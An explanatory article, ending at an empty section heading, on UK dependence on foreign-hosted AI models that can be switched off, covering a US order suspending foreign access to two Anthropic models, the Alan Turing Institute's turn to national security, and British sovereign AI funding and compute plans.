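# The Turing Institute head's warning that the UK cannot rely on AI others could switch off

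## The warning, and how access to an AI model can be cut off

On 10 October 2026 George Williamson, the new head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI), told the Guardian that the country should not "depend solely on systems we can't inspect or control", or on ones that others could restrict or switch off. Stan's *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (2026) reported that he named defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare as areas that now have AI built into them. There was a recent precedent on 12 June, when the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply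 only by disabling both models for every customer. Access returned on 1 July.

### Hosted and open-weight models

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model. For a large model, that means racks of specialised chips; "compute" refers both to the chips and to time on them. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. The companies that make them mostly keep the weights private, so customers receive the model's answers but not the file.

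Suppose a British hospital uses software that drafts discharge letters from doctors' notes. The software adds instructions to the notes, attaches a digital key that identifies the hospital's account (or, more often, its software supplier's), encrypts everything and sends it over the internet to the model's provider, where a gateway program checks the key. If the account is open and covers this model, the gateway passes the text to a machine in a data centre, which may be in Britain or Virginia and may belong to a cloud company rather than the model's developer. The machine's chips hold the model's weights in memory and compute the letter a fragment of a word at a time, and the text reaches the ward within seconds. The provider may also keep a copy. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days, which it says it needs to research and block misuse.

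A hosted model runs on computers its provider controls, and users reach it over a network, so they can lose access at once. A gateway checks every request against the provider's records. To end a hospital's service, the provider changes an entry in those records, and the hospital's next request returns an error message.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and adapt it under its licence. The hospital, or an NHS data centre that serves many hospitals, copies the file once. After that, the doctor's request goes to a machine the health service runs, without passing through an outside gateway. But the health service must then do the provider's job. It has to buy the chips, keep enough of them free for busy periods, patch the software, and check for itself how often the model gets a drug dose wrong.

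In an intermediate arrangement, a developer keeps its weights secret but installs them on a customer's machines under contract. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who want Britain to run frontier AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch" and regard building a British frontier model as an impossible task. How much protection this gives would depend on the installation. If the software has to contact the developer periodically to renew its licence, the developer can still cut off access by refusing to renew it. Keeping the machines in Britain is not enough either. The June order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, so a data centre in Slough run by Anthropic itself would presumably have stopped serving the two models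 along with the rest.

### Where the service can fail

Several parties besides the hospital have a hand in that one request, and each can end it.

| What happens | Who decides | How fast it bites | Would holding the weights on British-run computers help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider closes an account | The provider | Minutes | Yes |
| The provider withdraws a model | The provider | Usually months, with notice | Yes, while the old model remains good enough |
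| The provider changes its terms | The provider | Weeks or months | Mostly; the licence on the downloaded copy still applies |
| A government orders the provider to stop | The provider's home government | Hours | Yes for a copy already in hand, no for later versions |
| The cloud company stops hosting | The cloud company or its home government | Hours to months | Yes, if the machines do not depend on that company |
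| Software updates stop | Software makers or their governments | Weeks or months, as flaws come to light | No |
| Chips and spare parts stop arriving | Manufacturers and exporting governments | Months or years | Partly; installed machines keep running |

Only the government order has a recent case on this scale to time it by. The other speeds are rough, and contracts vary.

Decisions by the provider are the most ordinary of these and probably the most frequent. Companies routinely retire old models, and a hospital that has tested its letters on one model then has to test them again on the next. A change of terms can also shut a customer out while the service keeps running. For example, a hospital whose rules forbid outside copies of patient notes could not have used Fable 5 under the 30-day retention policy. Providers can also go out of business. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the fragility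 of some frontier developers' business models, which have needed huge and continuing investment. Williamson also spoke of both commercial and political pressures on access.

A government order is rarer and much faster. Anthropic received the June directive at 5:21pm Washington time on a Friday, late evening in Britain, and announced the shutdown the same day. The directive was an export control, a legal restriction on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* explains that a rule about foreigners cut off Americans too because a hosted service can block a country fairly easily, but has no simple way to sort hundreds of millions of users by citizenship unless it knows who each of them is. British users can therefore lose access under an order that isn't aimed at Britain.

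Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. A hospital whose software could switch models would have had a somewhat weaker service that weekend instead of none, without needing any British technology. A model that an organisation keeps ready for such an outage is called a fallback model. The cheapest kind is another hosted model, but an order covering every American provider would cut off the fallback along with the original.

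Downloaded weights are harder to cut off because nobody can remotely delete them from a British machine, but they are still politically vulnerable. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States has reportedly considered restricting its own organisations' use of Chinese open-weight models. If the US government asked its allies to do the same, Britain's main supply and its fallback could both end up under the control of one government. The downloaded models would still run, but the British government, under pressure from the country that supplies nearly all its other AI, would have to decide whether a hospital could lawfully keep using them.

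Cloud companies can also cut off access to a model, which is easy to overlook. Tech Policy Press' *Rethinking Sovereign AI as Strategy* observes that even countries with "sovereign" facilities often rely on Amazon, Microsoft or Google to operate them. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on machines rented from one of these firms no longer depends on a foreign AI developer for access, but it now depends on a foreign cloud company. It is still better off than before, because it can move the model to any other data centre with suitable chips to spare. The move might take days, or a good deal longer if thousands of other organisations are looking for chips in the same week. Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, counts domestic data centres as a partial gain in sovereignty even when foreign firms build them or supply the parts. "Partial" seems right, because British law applies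 to the building but the people who know how to keep it running may work for a foreign firm.

The UK's AI hardware will still come from abroad. Tom Fowler, a data scientist at the consultancy Kainos, accepts this in *What does Sovereign AI mean in a UK context?* (2026) and asks for assured access to chips from a range of trusted companies. A chip embargo would at least take effect slowly. The closest evidence is from US controls on chip sales to China. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), these controls limit Chinese companies' compute but did not stop one of them, DeepSeek, from releasing a strong open-weight model far more cheaply than its American competitors. That is only mildly reassuring for Britain, which has no electronics industry comparable to China's to fall back on. But DeepSeek had to build a new model under these limits,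 and running an existing one takes much less compute.

Losing software updates would cause problems sooner than losing chips. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the AI-assisted attacks documented so far got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. A hospital machine that no longer receives patches gradually becomes vulnerable to such attacks, whoever owns the AI model on it.

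### Ownership, inspection and assured access

Williamson wants Britain to have AI systems it can inspect, some AI it can use without anyone's permission, and smaller models that are nationally owned. These are separate goals, and achieving one does not guarantee the other two, though people often talk as though it did.

Inspecting a model does not guarantee continued access to it. Before Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic had outside testers attack its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. They included the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. British officials had therefore examined the model about as closely as any foreign government is likely to, yet British users still lost it on 12 June. Testers can learn a lot by sending requests and reading the replies, much as a customer does, but they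 can inspect a model more deeply by studying its weights, and more deeply still by finding out what text the developer trained it on. Publishing the weights does not by itself disclose the training text.

Owning a model does not guarantee access to it either. A British company might own its model outright but run it on chips rented from an American cloud company. If the cloud company cuts off the service, the British company still has the model file but has nowhere to run it. A hospital that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machine has access that is about as secure as possible for everyday purposes, even though the developer wrote the licence and keeps its rights to the model.

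Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The June order showed that a contract with Anthropic was no defence against Anthropic's own government. The guarantee would have to come from that same government, and although it would make a sudden cut-off more embarrassing and damaging, it would be less secure than holding a copy of the model.

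The previous Conservative government sorted critical technologies under an "own-collaborate-access" framework. The Labour government has not mentioned this framework in any of its publications, according to a Commons committee report of 7 July covered in Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*. Fowler's proposal spans the framework's categories. He sees only marginal value in adding a British foundation model to the many that exist, and would rather secure the right to benchmark, evaluate and adapt models of every kind, whoever made them.

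Which of the three a user needs depends on the job. Discharge letters mainly require continued access, plus enough testing to trust the output. An intelligence agency may care about inspection at least as much. Some needs may be beyond any model that Britain can download, in which case it would have to rely on a foreign promise of access or go without. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that even where "good enough" AI meets most of a country's needs, the country may still want assured access to frontier models for a few specialised purposes.

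### What people mean by AI sovereignty

AI sovereignty is a state's ability to make and carry out its own choices about AI. Nearly everyone who uses the term could accept that definition, but they disagree about how much a country must produce at home to have that ability.

Data sovereignty, which concerns legal jurisdiction over personal and government data, can be confused with cloud sovereignty, which concerns where a service runs and who controls access to it. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) takes this distinction from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). A hospital could keep every patient record in Britain, in compliance with British law, and still lose access to the AI model that reads them.

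Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?* is at the home-production end, defining the term as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Lee was writing for Nvidia, which sells the chips a country would buy to do this. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reply in effect that almost no country could manage it, because the supply chain crosses borders and has bottlenecks at every level, from minerals and energy to chips, data and the models themselves. They place Britain among the countries with strength in several of these layers but not all. They propose "managed interdependence" instead, in which a country works out whom it depends on at each layer, spreads the risk over more suppliers, and insists on being able to switch. Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, takes donations from Amazon, Google, Meta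 and Microsoft, which would lose business if countries went their own way, so both sides of this argument have commercial interests behind them. The point about bottlenecks still holds, and Fowler's resigned view of British chip-making is one example of it.

Most British definitions are closer to the other end, and treat sovereignty as having secure choices. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* defines it as the ability to act strategically, with real options over infrastructure, models and partners. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, asks for enough influence over AI to meet national goals and stay resilient under pressure, as paraphrased in EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs on 10 March 2026 that, in his own view, technology sovereignty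 is a state's ability to have "strategic leverage" and so ensure continued access to critical inputs (Parallel Parliament, *Technology Sovereignty*, 2026). But thirteen days later he said in a written answer that there was no single internationally agreed definition, and when the chair of the Commons technology committee pressed him on the point, Narayan (2026) replied with a list of programmes.

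In that March debate, which Parallel Parliament (2026) also carries, a member of the same committee had defined sovereign technology more bluntly, as something a foreign power could not switch off. The MP's example was the International Criminal Court's loss of Microsoft systems, though Microsoft has denied that it ever suspended services to the court. The two definitions differ on timing. Britain might have enough leverage to negotiate a service's return within weeks and still have no working service on the first morning. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) similarly argues that softer definitions in general can give a false sense of security while the vendors keep the real leverage. But Britain has no prospect of meeting the MP's definition if it is applied strictly to chips and updates as well as models.

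The Council advised ministers to decide case by case "where national capability matters" and "where dependence is acceptable", as Koopman quoted in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (2026). The hospital's discharge letters are an easy case, since doctors can go back to typing them for three weeks. Losing access would be much harder on a team that relies on a frontier model to find intruders in the hospital's network.

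## The Alan Turing Institute's turn to national security, 2014 to mid-2026

The institute that Williamson runs began as a data science project. In the 2014 Budget the Chancellor, George Osborne, promised £42 million over five years for a research centre named after the wartime code-breaker Alan Turing. The government's announcement, *Plans for world class research centre in the UK*, set the aim of leading the world in analysing "big data". The institute opened in 2015 and added AI to its remit two years later, at the government's request.

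### Who pays for the institute, and who can direct it

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds university research, chose five universities to lead the Alan Turing Institute. The University of Edinburgh's *Big day for big data* lists them as Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London. They set it up as a joint venture, and its chief did not answer to the science minister, contrary to what TechRadar's *Government pouring millions into Turing-inspired big data research institute* had reported in 2014. The institute is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, so it has trustees and no shareholders. The founding agreement let every trustee veto decisions, and the universities kept this power after they stopped contributing to the core budget, as an independent panel noted in EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review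 of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024).

EPSRC is the main public funder. Its core grant pays for management, offices and some of the research, and was about £15 million a year when the panel did its work in 2023. The next settlement was larger, at £100 million over five years. Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* puts the charity's total income at £45 million in the year to March 2024, most of it from the government. The rest has come from companies and charitable funders, including the Lloyd's Register Foundation, which gave £10 million for engineering research.

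Ministers have little formal control over the institute. They do not choose its chief executive or chair and have no part in setting its strategy, the technology policy writer Alex Chalmers wrote in UnHerd (2025). They approve the overall strategy of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body to which EPSRC belongs, but a 2017 law bars them from then interfering in UKRI's funding decisions. In September 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the House of Lords that the institute was "of course an independent institution" (Parallel Parliament, *Open Artificial Intelligence Service*, 2025), but by then another minister had already told it what to work on.

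### The criticisms, and what the institute's defenders said

The oldest complaint was that nobody had settled what the institute was for. The 2023 panel heard disagreement over whether it should advise the government, do research itself or bring other researchers together. Some academics said a single university could have run its programmes, and some saw it as a rival for grants. The panel also struggled to tell from the institute's documents how it had spent its core funding. But the panel partly blamed EPSRC, whose year-by-year funding had made long-term planning risky.

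The same panel thought well of the research. Its examples include a system that controlled a section of airspace in live trials with the national air traffic service. Another project, IceNet, forecasts Arctic sea ice six months ahead with about a two-thousandth of the computing that conventional methods need. The panel recommended five more years of funding on four conditions, the first of which was a change in governance. By March 2024 the institute had rewritten its constitution.

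The more damaging charge concerned large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In June 2023, Tony Blair and William Hague argued that the institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" and wanted its functions wound down, as Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation new national AI laboratory* reported. *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), a long and hostile essay carried on Alec Muffett's blog, gives more detailed evidence: the institute's publications did not mention language models until early 2023, and its 66-page strategy of that year mentions them once. The essay attributes this to senior computer scientists in British universities, who had made their names in other branches of AI and doubted that neural networks would keep improving as they grew. Many of the institute's fellows also worked there for only a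 day or two a week, and one former employee recalled that some treated it as "a fancy coffee room".

The institute's senior researchers replied that language models had taken the whole world by surprise. That is a fair answer to the charge that the institute failed to build one, since its core grant of £15 million a year was never going to pay for a competitor to OpenAI, but a poor answer to the charge that it failed to notice them. British newspapers had covered OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back an early model, GPT-2, and reading about the subject would have required little money. The essay's claims about the institute's culture are harder to judge because they rest largely on anonymous interviews.

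Even this critic made an exception for the defence and security programme, which had its own staff and research agenda. Its best-known part is the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which the institute launched in 2022. A security researcher at Google DeepMind called it "the best bit of Turing", and the essay suggested keeping it even if the government broke up the rest. The programme also had customers in government, and by 2023 the institute was working with the Ministry of Defence, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the security service MI5.

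Staff had different grievances. At the end of 2024, during a round of cost-cutting, 93 employees signed a letter expressing no confidence in the leadership. In August 2025 whistleblowers complained to the Charity Commission, the regulator, that the leadership had misused public funds, failed in the charity's mission and presided over a "toxic internal culture". The chair, Doug Gurr, said there was "no substance" to the accusations in an interview for the BBC's *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'*.

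Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers* adds that an independent investigation of an earlier complaint, made to UKRI, had found no concerns. This is less reassuring than it sounds. In a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), Vallance said that UKRI had passed an anonymous complaint to the institute's own whistleblowing team rather than investigating it itself, and had later received the response to an independent review. Chalmers attributed the August complaint to staff whose projects had been cut. That may explain the timing, but staff about to lose their jobs could still be right about the institute's spending.

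By the summer of 2025, employees were attacking the leadership for cutting too much, while outsiders wanted it to cut far more. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025) reported that in July the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted the institute "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up".

### Peter Kyle's letter

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to Gurr that same month. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* quotes him as asking the institute to "prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities" and suggesting that it overhaul its leadership team to suit this "renewed purpose". Until then, the institute's three main themes had been health, the environment and defence. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes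 him as wanting its non-defence work "reoriented" to support the new focus.

The whistleblowers said Kyle had threatened to take away the £100 million. The published parts of the letter are somewhat milder. Kyle wrote that the institute should keep receiving the money it needed for its reforms, but that its longer-term funding might be reviewed the following year and that further government investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" in his letter. He also expected the reforms to reduce its dependence on government funding from 2026–27. Those demands are hard to reconcile, because the government is the main buyer of defence and intelligence research in Britain. Perhaps Kyle had in mind Ministry of Defence contracts in place of research grants, or money from defence companies.

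The wider pressure came from the defence budget. Britain had just committed to a NATO target of spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035, of which up to 1.5 percentage points could go on security-related investment outside the armed forces. When reporters asked whether the institute's funding would count, Downing Street replied that this part of the target would include investments that "raise the overall resilience of our society". The answer did not confirm that the funding would count, but it gave any publicly funded body a reason to describe its work as resilience.

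Louis Mosley, who runs the British arm of Palantir, a data company that supplies the armed forces, thought the shift was a good idea. Others objected to the loss of civilian research and argued that defence work did not belong at the institute. The institute had already cut projects on health inequality and online safety, among others, and a strict reading of Kyle's letter left little room for new ones like them. Lib Dem Voice's *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D* argued that defence research needs security clearances and specialist facilities that a converted civilian institute lacks, and that Britain already had dedicated bodies for it. One of the bodies it named, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, is part of the Turing Institute, which somewhat weakens that argument. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, did not think the defence focus "inherently problematic"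 but objected to its use as cover for a failure of management, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*.

In *Ten years of Turing* (2025), a set of slides, a Cambridge computer scientist who had been involved from the early days complains of "noisy side channels from government undermining research independence" and also calls the original arrangement "daft".

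Chalmers wrote on 14 August that the institute had decided to ignore Kyle, and took this as a sign of how little power ministers had. The next day Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, published their reply. They agreed to "step up" the institute's work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, and to build closer relations with those communities at board level. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) also quotes their reservation that they would continue health and environmental work where it supported the government's missions and the interests of their private and philanthropic funders. Chalmers was right that ministers had little legal power over the institute. But it is a charity that gets most of its income from the state, so a letter was enough. Vallance later described the letter to Parliament as "proposing"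 a set of changes, in another written answer carried by Parallel Parliament (2025).

### What the institute changed

Innes announced her resignation in early September, while the Charity Commission was running a compliance case, as Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported. By the autumn the institute had closed, completed or spun out 78 research projects that did not fit its new direction. Kyle's letter can only partly explain this, although Computer Weekly attributes it to the letter, because the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, had said in April, three months before Kyle wrote, that only 22 of 104 projects would continue. The letter had more effect on what came next than on how many projects the institute dropped.

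The new programme of October 2025 centred on a mission to develop tools that protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattack. The institute also planned to work more closely with the armed forces and intelligence agencies on the security of AI systems, sensing and threat assessment. Its board commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore who had recently commanded the Royal Air Force's air and space warfare centre, to advise on how it could best serve the government's defence ambitions. Environmental research continued, and Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) describes a plan to build "sovereign capability for environmental forecasting". The institute had been forecasting sea ice for years, so some of this was existing work under a new label, though a label that matches the funder's priorities can decide which project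 gets renewed.

In April 2026 UKRI published the results of an independent midterm review, summarised in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The reviewers again saw clear evidence of scientific excellence, but they judged the institute's value for money and its fit with national strategy "not yet satisfactory". They recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core", a return to outside scientific scrutiny, and an agreed way of measuring value for money. The 2023 panel, which had reviewed the institute for the same funder less than three years earlier, had supported three missions, including health and the environment.

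### George Williamson's appointment

Williamson, who would have to carry this out, had since 2021 been head of His Majesty's Government Communications Centre (HMGCC), which makes specialist equipment for the intelligence agencies and other national security work. HMGCC was founded in 1938 and is based at Hanslope Park in Milton Keynes. The institute announced his appointment in spring 2026, and Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'* reported in April that he would start in May. HMGCC announced that his successor, Simon Fabri, took over on 11 May, and that Williamson had by then left to join the institute. Gurr had also left, to chair the competition regulator, so the institute changed both its leaders within a few weeks.

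Williamson's remit was the review's single mission. UKRI said it would work with him on a plan with measures of success by September 2026, and then have the plan independently assessed.

This history accounts for much of the vocabulary he used in October, when he warned against relying on AI that others could switch off. "Resilience" was in the reviewers' recommendation before he started, and "sovereign capabilities" was in Kyle's letter nine months before that. The subject also suits his previous job. An engineer who supplies intelligence agencies has to ask who made each component and whether an adversary could tamper with it or stop it working, and he would naturally ask the same about an AI model. He also had an institutional reason to raise the subject, because the institute's future funding depended on showing that it met a national security need, and it could offer to help address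 a shortage of British-controlled AI.

None of this makes the warning wrong. People whose job is to look for points of failure tend to find more of them than others do, and some are real. Williamson had been at the institute for about a month when the US government's order cut off British users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

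## Britain's plans for AI of its own, from January 2025 to mid-2026

The British government had been planning for AI of its own for seventeen months when the June order arrived. The planning began with its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and government adviser, wrote at Peter Kyle's request. Most of the plan's 50 recommendations concern data centres, skills and the use of AI in public services. The parts relevant to Williamson's later warning are a short final section on "homegrown AI" and some paragraphs near the start about who should own the computers.

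### What the Action Plan asked for

Clifford expected AI to be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by 2029 if progress continued at the same pace, and he wanted Britain to have its own frontier AI companies by the end of the decade. He doubted that private investors would pay for this, at least for the next two or three years, because the leading developers were already far ahead. He thought the state would have to step in, much as the industrial planning agencies of Japan and Singapore did in the 1960s.

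Clifford's last recommendation was for a new public body, UK Sovereign AI, with the job of "maximising the UK's stake in frontier AI". It would invest in companies, set up joint ventures, and offer compute, public data and help with recruiting from abroad. In return, Britain would get a share of the gains and some influence over how frontier AI was governed. Clifford would have accepted either a new British developer or a partnership with an existing frontier company, which could well be foreign. A partnership would be far cheaper, but owning shares in an American company does not protect a foreign investor's access when the US government orders that company to cut foreigners off.

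Clifford distinguished between "sovereign" compute, which the public sector owns or allocates, "domestic" compute, which private companies own and run in Britain, and "international" compute, which Britain uses by agreement with friendly countries. He expected the sovereign part to be the smallest. One of its purposes was to keep critical services supplied with compute "in times of market disruption". This is close to Williamson's concern, but Clifford was thinking of a shortage of computers, whereas the problem in June 2026 was that models were unavailable.

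Ministers adopted the plan and, in a January 2026 progress report also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), counted 38 of its 50 actions as met. They had agreed to Clifford's twentyfold expansion of public AI compute and promised the new unit up to £500 million, which is too little for the kind of frontier company he had in mind. Training an advanced general-purpose model already cost more than £1 billion in late 2025, according to the University of Cambridge policy brief *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), and the unit had to spread its money over many companies.

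### The Compute Roadmap

In July 2025, the government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised up to £2 billion for computing by 2030. More than half was for the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers that researchers, start-ups and public bodies can apply to use. Its capacity was to rise from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS (one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second). Up to £750 million more was for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, mainly for scientific simulation such as climate modelling. The Edinburgh machine was due to start work in early 2027, but that date looks unlikely because the government had still not put it out to tender in June 2026.

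Clifford had assumed that the compute AI needs would keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate it grows twentyfold in a little over two years and about a thousandfold in five. If he was right, the planned twentyfold increase would leave Britain's public machines further behind the leading developers' in 2030 than they were in 2025. He wanted an up-to-date research service that could train several models a year, which is a more modest aim than competing with OpenAI, and he admitted that Britain would have to "run to stand still".

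The roadmap also contains the government's fullest explanation of sovereignty in compute. Ministers wanted to be able to direct compute to national priorities, protect sensitive data and support public services on Britain's own terms, but they wrote, "We do not define sovereignty as isolation or self-sufficiency." In practice this meant having enough capacity "physically located in the UK" and in line with national goals, while continuing to buy from the world's best suppliers.

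This works better for public machines than for private ones. The government can choose who gets priority on the AI Research Resource, and it said it would do so in emergencies, including "security scenarios". In principle, it could suspend researchers' work on a supercomputer in Bristol and run an open-weight model there for hospitals. But most of Britain's compute will be in private data centres, many of them in "AI Growth Zones", where the government speeds up planning and power connections. Ministers wrote that these zones would ensure "we are not reliant on overseas providers". They had no good grounds for this, since they were seeking foreign investors to build there, and a foreign government could still give orders to a company that runs a data centre in Britain.

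### The Sovereign AI Unit

Clifford's unit started before it had much money. Its early projects included £8 million for OpenBind, which is building a public dataset for drug discovery, and partnerships with two foreign developers, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere. The government described these partnerships as a way to gain a UK "stake" in frontier AI. They were non-binding memoranda, and the University of Cambridge team had warned in November 2025 that Britain could do little to enforce them. Fable 5 became unavailable in June despite the memorandum with Anthropic.

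The unit's investment fund opened on 16 April 2026. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, launched it with the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, a press release that compares it to a venture capital firm "with the muscle of the state behind it". It can support a company in several ways:

- It buys shares, usually at an early stage and alongside private investors. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) sets a limit of £10 million per investment.
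- It gives free time on the public supercomputers, up to a million chip-hours per start-up. That is roughly 114 chips running for a year.
- It pays for research and for shared assets such as datasets. The UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* could spend up to £160 million over four years, if officials approve the later rounds.
- It pays for a company's first ten visas for researchers and gets decisions on them within a working day.

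Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Sovereign AI Fund* that ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, while a state-owned company, British Technology Investments, makes the investments. He said the government would judge the fund's value for money by whether strategically important companies grew and stayed in Britain, whether private investors joined in, and whether the wider industry became stronger. The fund could do well on all of these measures without making hospitals any less dependent on foreign AI.

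Its first seven companies show this. Callosum, the only one to receive an equity investment at the launch, writes software that lets different makes of chip work together, which could eventually make it easier to avoid relying on any one chip supplier. The other six received supercomputer time. Two of them work directly on the problem of access. Cosine builds coding models that run entirely on the customer's own machines, for defence and other regulated industries, and Doubleword helps organisations run models in their own secure environments instead of on a foreign cloud. The rest work on brain disease, industrial biology, simulated worlds, and AI agents that learn from use. In May the fund added Ineffable Intelligence, which is developing new learning algorithms, and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British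 AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, set up Isomorphic in 2021.

None of this contradicts the fund's stated aims, because it had never promised independence. Its managers wrote in May that they would build a "sovereign edge" in a few fields where Britain could win, not a "sovereign wall" around the whole industry. The theory is that a country has bargaining power if the rest of the world needs its companies. That may be right, but most start-ups with £10 million investments will never become indispensable, and those that do will take years.

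### Who owns the companies

In July 2026, *Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026), in the New Statesman, reported that more than one in three of the companies the fund had backed were US-owned and that the government had attached no conditions to the investments. The figures came from freedom of information requests by Darling's organisation, The New Contract, which wants more public control of technology. Darling concluded that the state was "helpless" to stop the companies from moving abroad or selling themselves to an American technology giant.

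The article includes no reply from the government. Narayan gave the closest thing to one a month earlier, when an MP asked how far the fund would reduce reliance on overseas AI infrastructure. He said the fund did not seek "total self-sufficiency", and that it combined money, compute and other help so that important companies would start, grow and "remain anchored in the UK".

Darling's figure of a third might mean only four companies, because the government had named only about ten by then, and the article does not define "US-owned". British start-ups often put the business under an American holding company to please American investors, while the staff and the work stay in Britain. "Helpless" is also too strong. The fund had secured a right of first refusal with several of the companies that received compute, which gives it an early chance at future investment but no veto over a sale. Under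 the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block or impose conditions on a takeover that threatens national security, but they have no comparable power to stop a founder from moving to San Francisco.

Still, an American parent company has to obey American orders, so Washington could cut British customers off from any model that one of these companies hosts. Darling's article, which is mostly about who gets the wealth, does not spell out this risk. Washington could not cut customers off from a copy already installed on their own machines, so for a user worried about a switch-off, how the company delivers its product may matter more than its owner's nationality.

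### The £1.1 billion plan

Kendall announced the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which parts of the press call the "£1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan", on 8 June 2026. This was four days before the US order and about a month before MPs published their warning, on 7 July, that allies might cut Britain off, so the plan was a response to neither. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* wrongly places it after the MPs' warning.

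Its total includes a good deal of money that the government had promised before.

| Item | Amount | How much was new in June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer for the AI Research Resource, due in 2030 | £750 million | Probably little or none |
| Development and testing of new chips | £120 million | All, as the government presents it |
| Skills, including bursaries and doctoral training | £80 million | £45 million |
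| Research on hardware security | £18 million | All |
| A venture fund for chip companies, run by the American firm Playground Global | Up to £150 million | All, subject to negotiations |

The money for the supercomputer may not be new, because ministers had already provisionally allocated about £750 million in the Compute Roadmap to expanding the AI Research Resource from 2027. The hardware plan calls the machine new but does not raise the resource's overall budget, so this looks like the same money with a more definite purpose. In that case, about £330 million of the £1.1 billion was new, and almost half of that is an investment the state-owned British Business Bank hopes to get back. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the accompanying press release, puts the Edinburgh supercomputer, a different machine with the same price, outside the £1.1 billion. The £500 million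 Sovereign AI Fund is also separate, although the plan mentions it.

None of the items pays for training a British model, and the new ideas are about chips. The supercomputer's £750 million includes £400 million for specialised chips. Of this, £150 million is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet if it meets an agreed specification. The government had earlier announced £100 million for this commitment. It hopes that British start-ups will win much of the business. The chips are for inference, which means running finished models, as a fallback would need to do.

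But the British firms mostly design chips and rely on factories abroad to make them. The plan acknowledges that the most advanced manufacturing is concentrated in a few places, and offers companies a network of "trusted" foreign and domestic manufacturers. A British design would give the country some leverage and a second source of supply, but it would not help much if the factory making the chips stopped delivering.

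*Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* listed "new approaches to foundational models" among the British strengths the technology secretary wanted to support, alongside life sciences and hardware. The Sovereign AI Fund also lists "next gen" models. This research might one day overtake today's methods, but it would not have helped anyone who lost access to Fable 5 that Friday. Andy Burnham's government, which had replaced Keir Starmer's by late July, kept up the push for British chips, according to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026).

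### The missing customers

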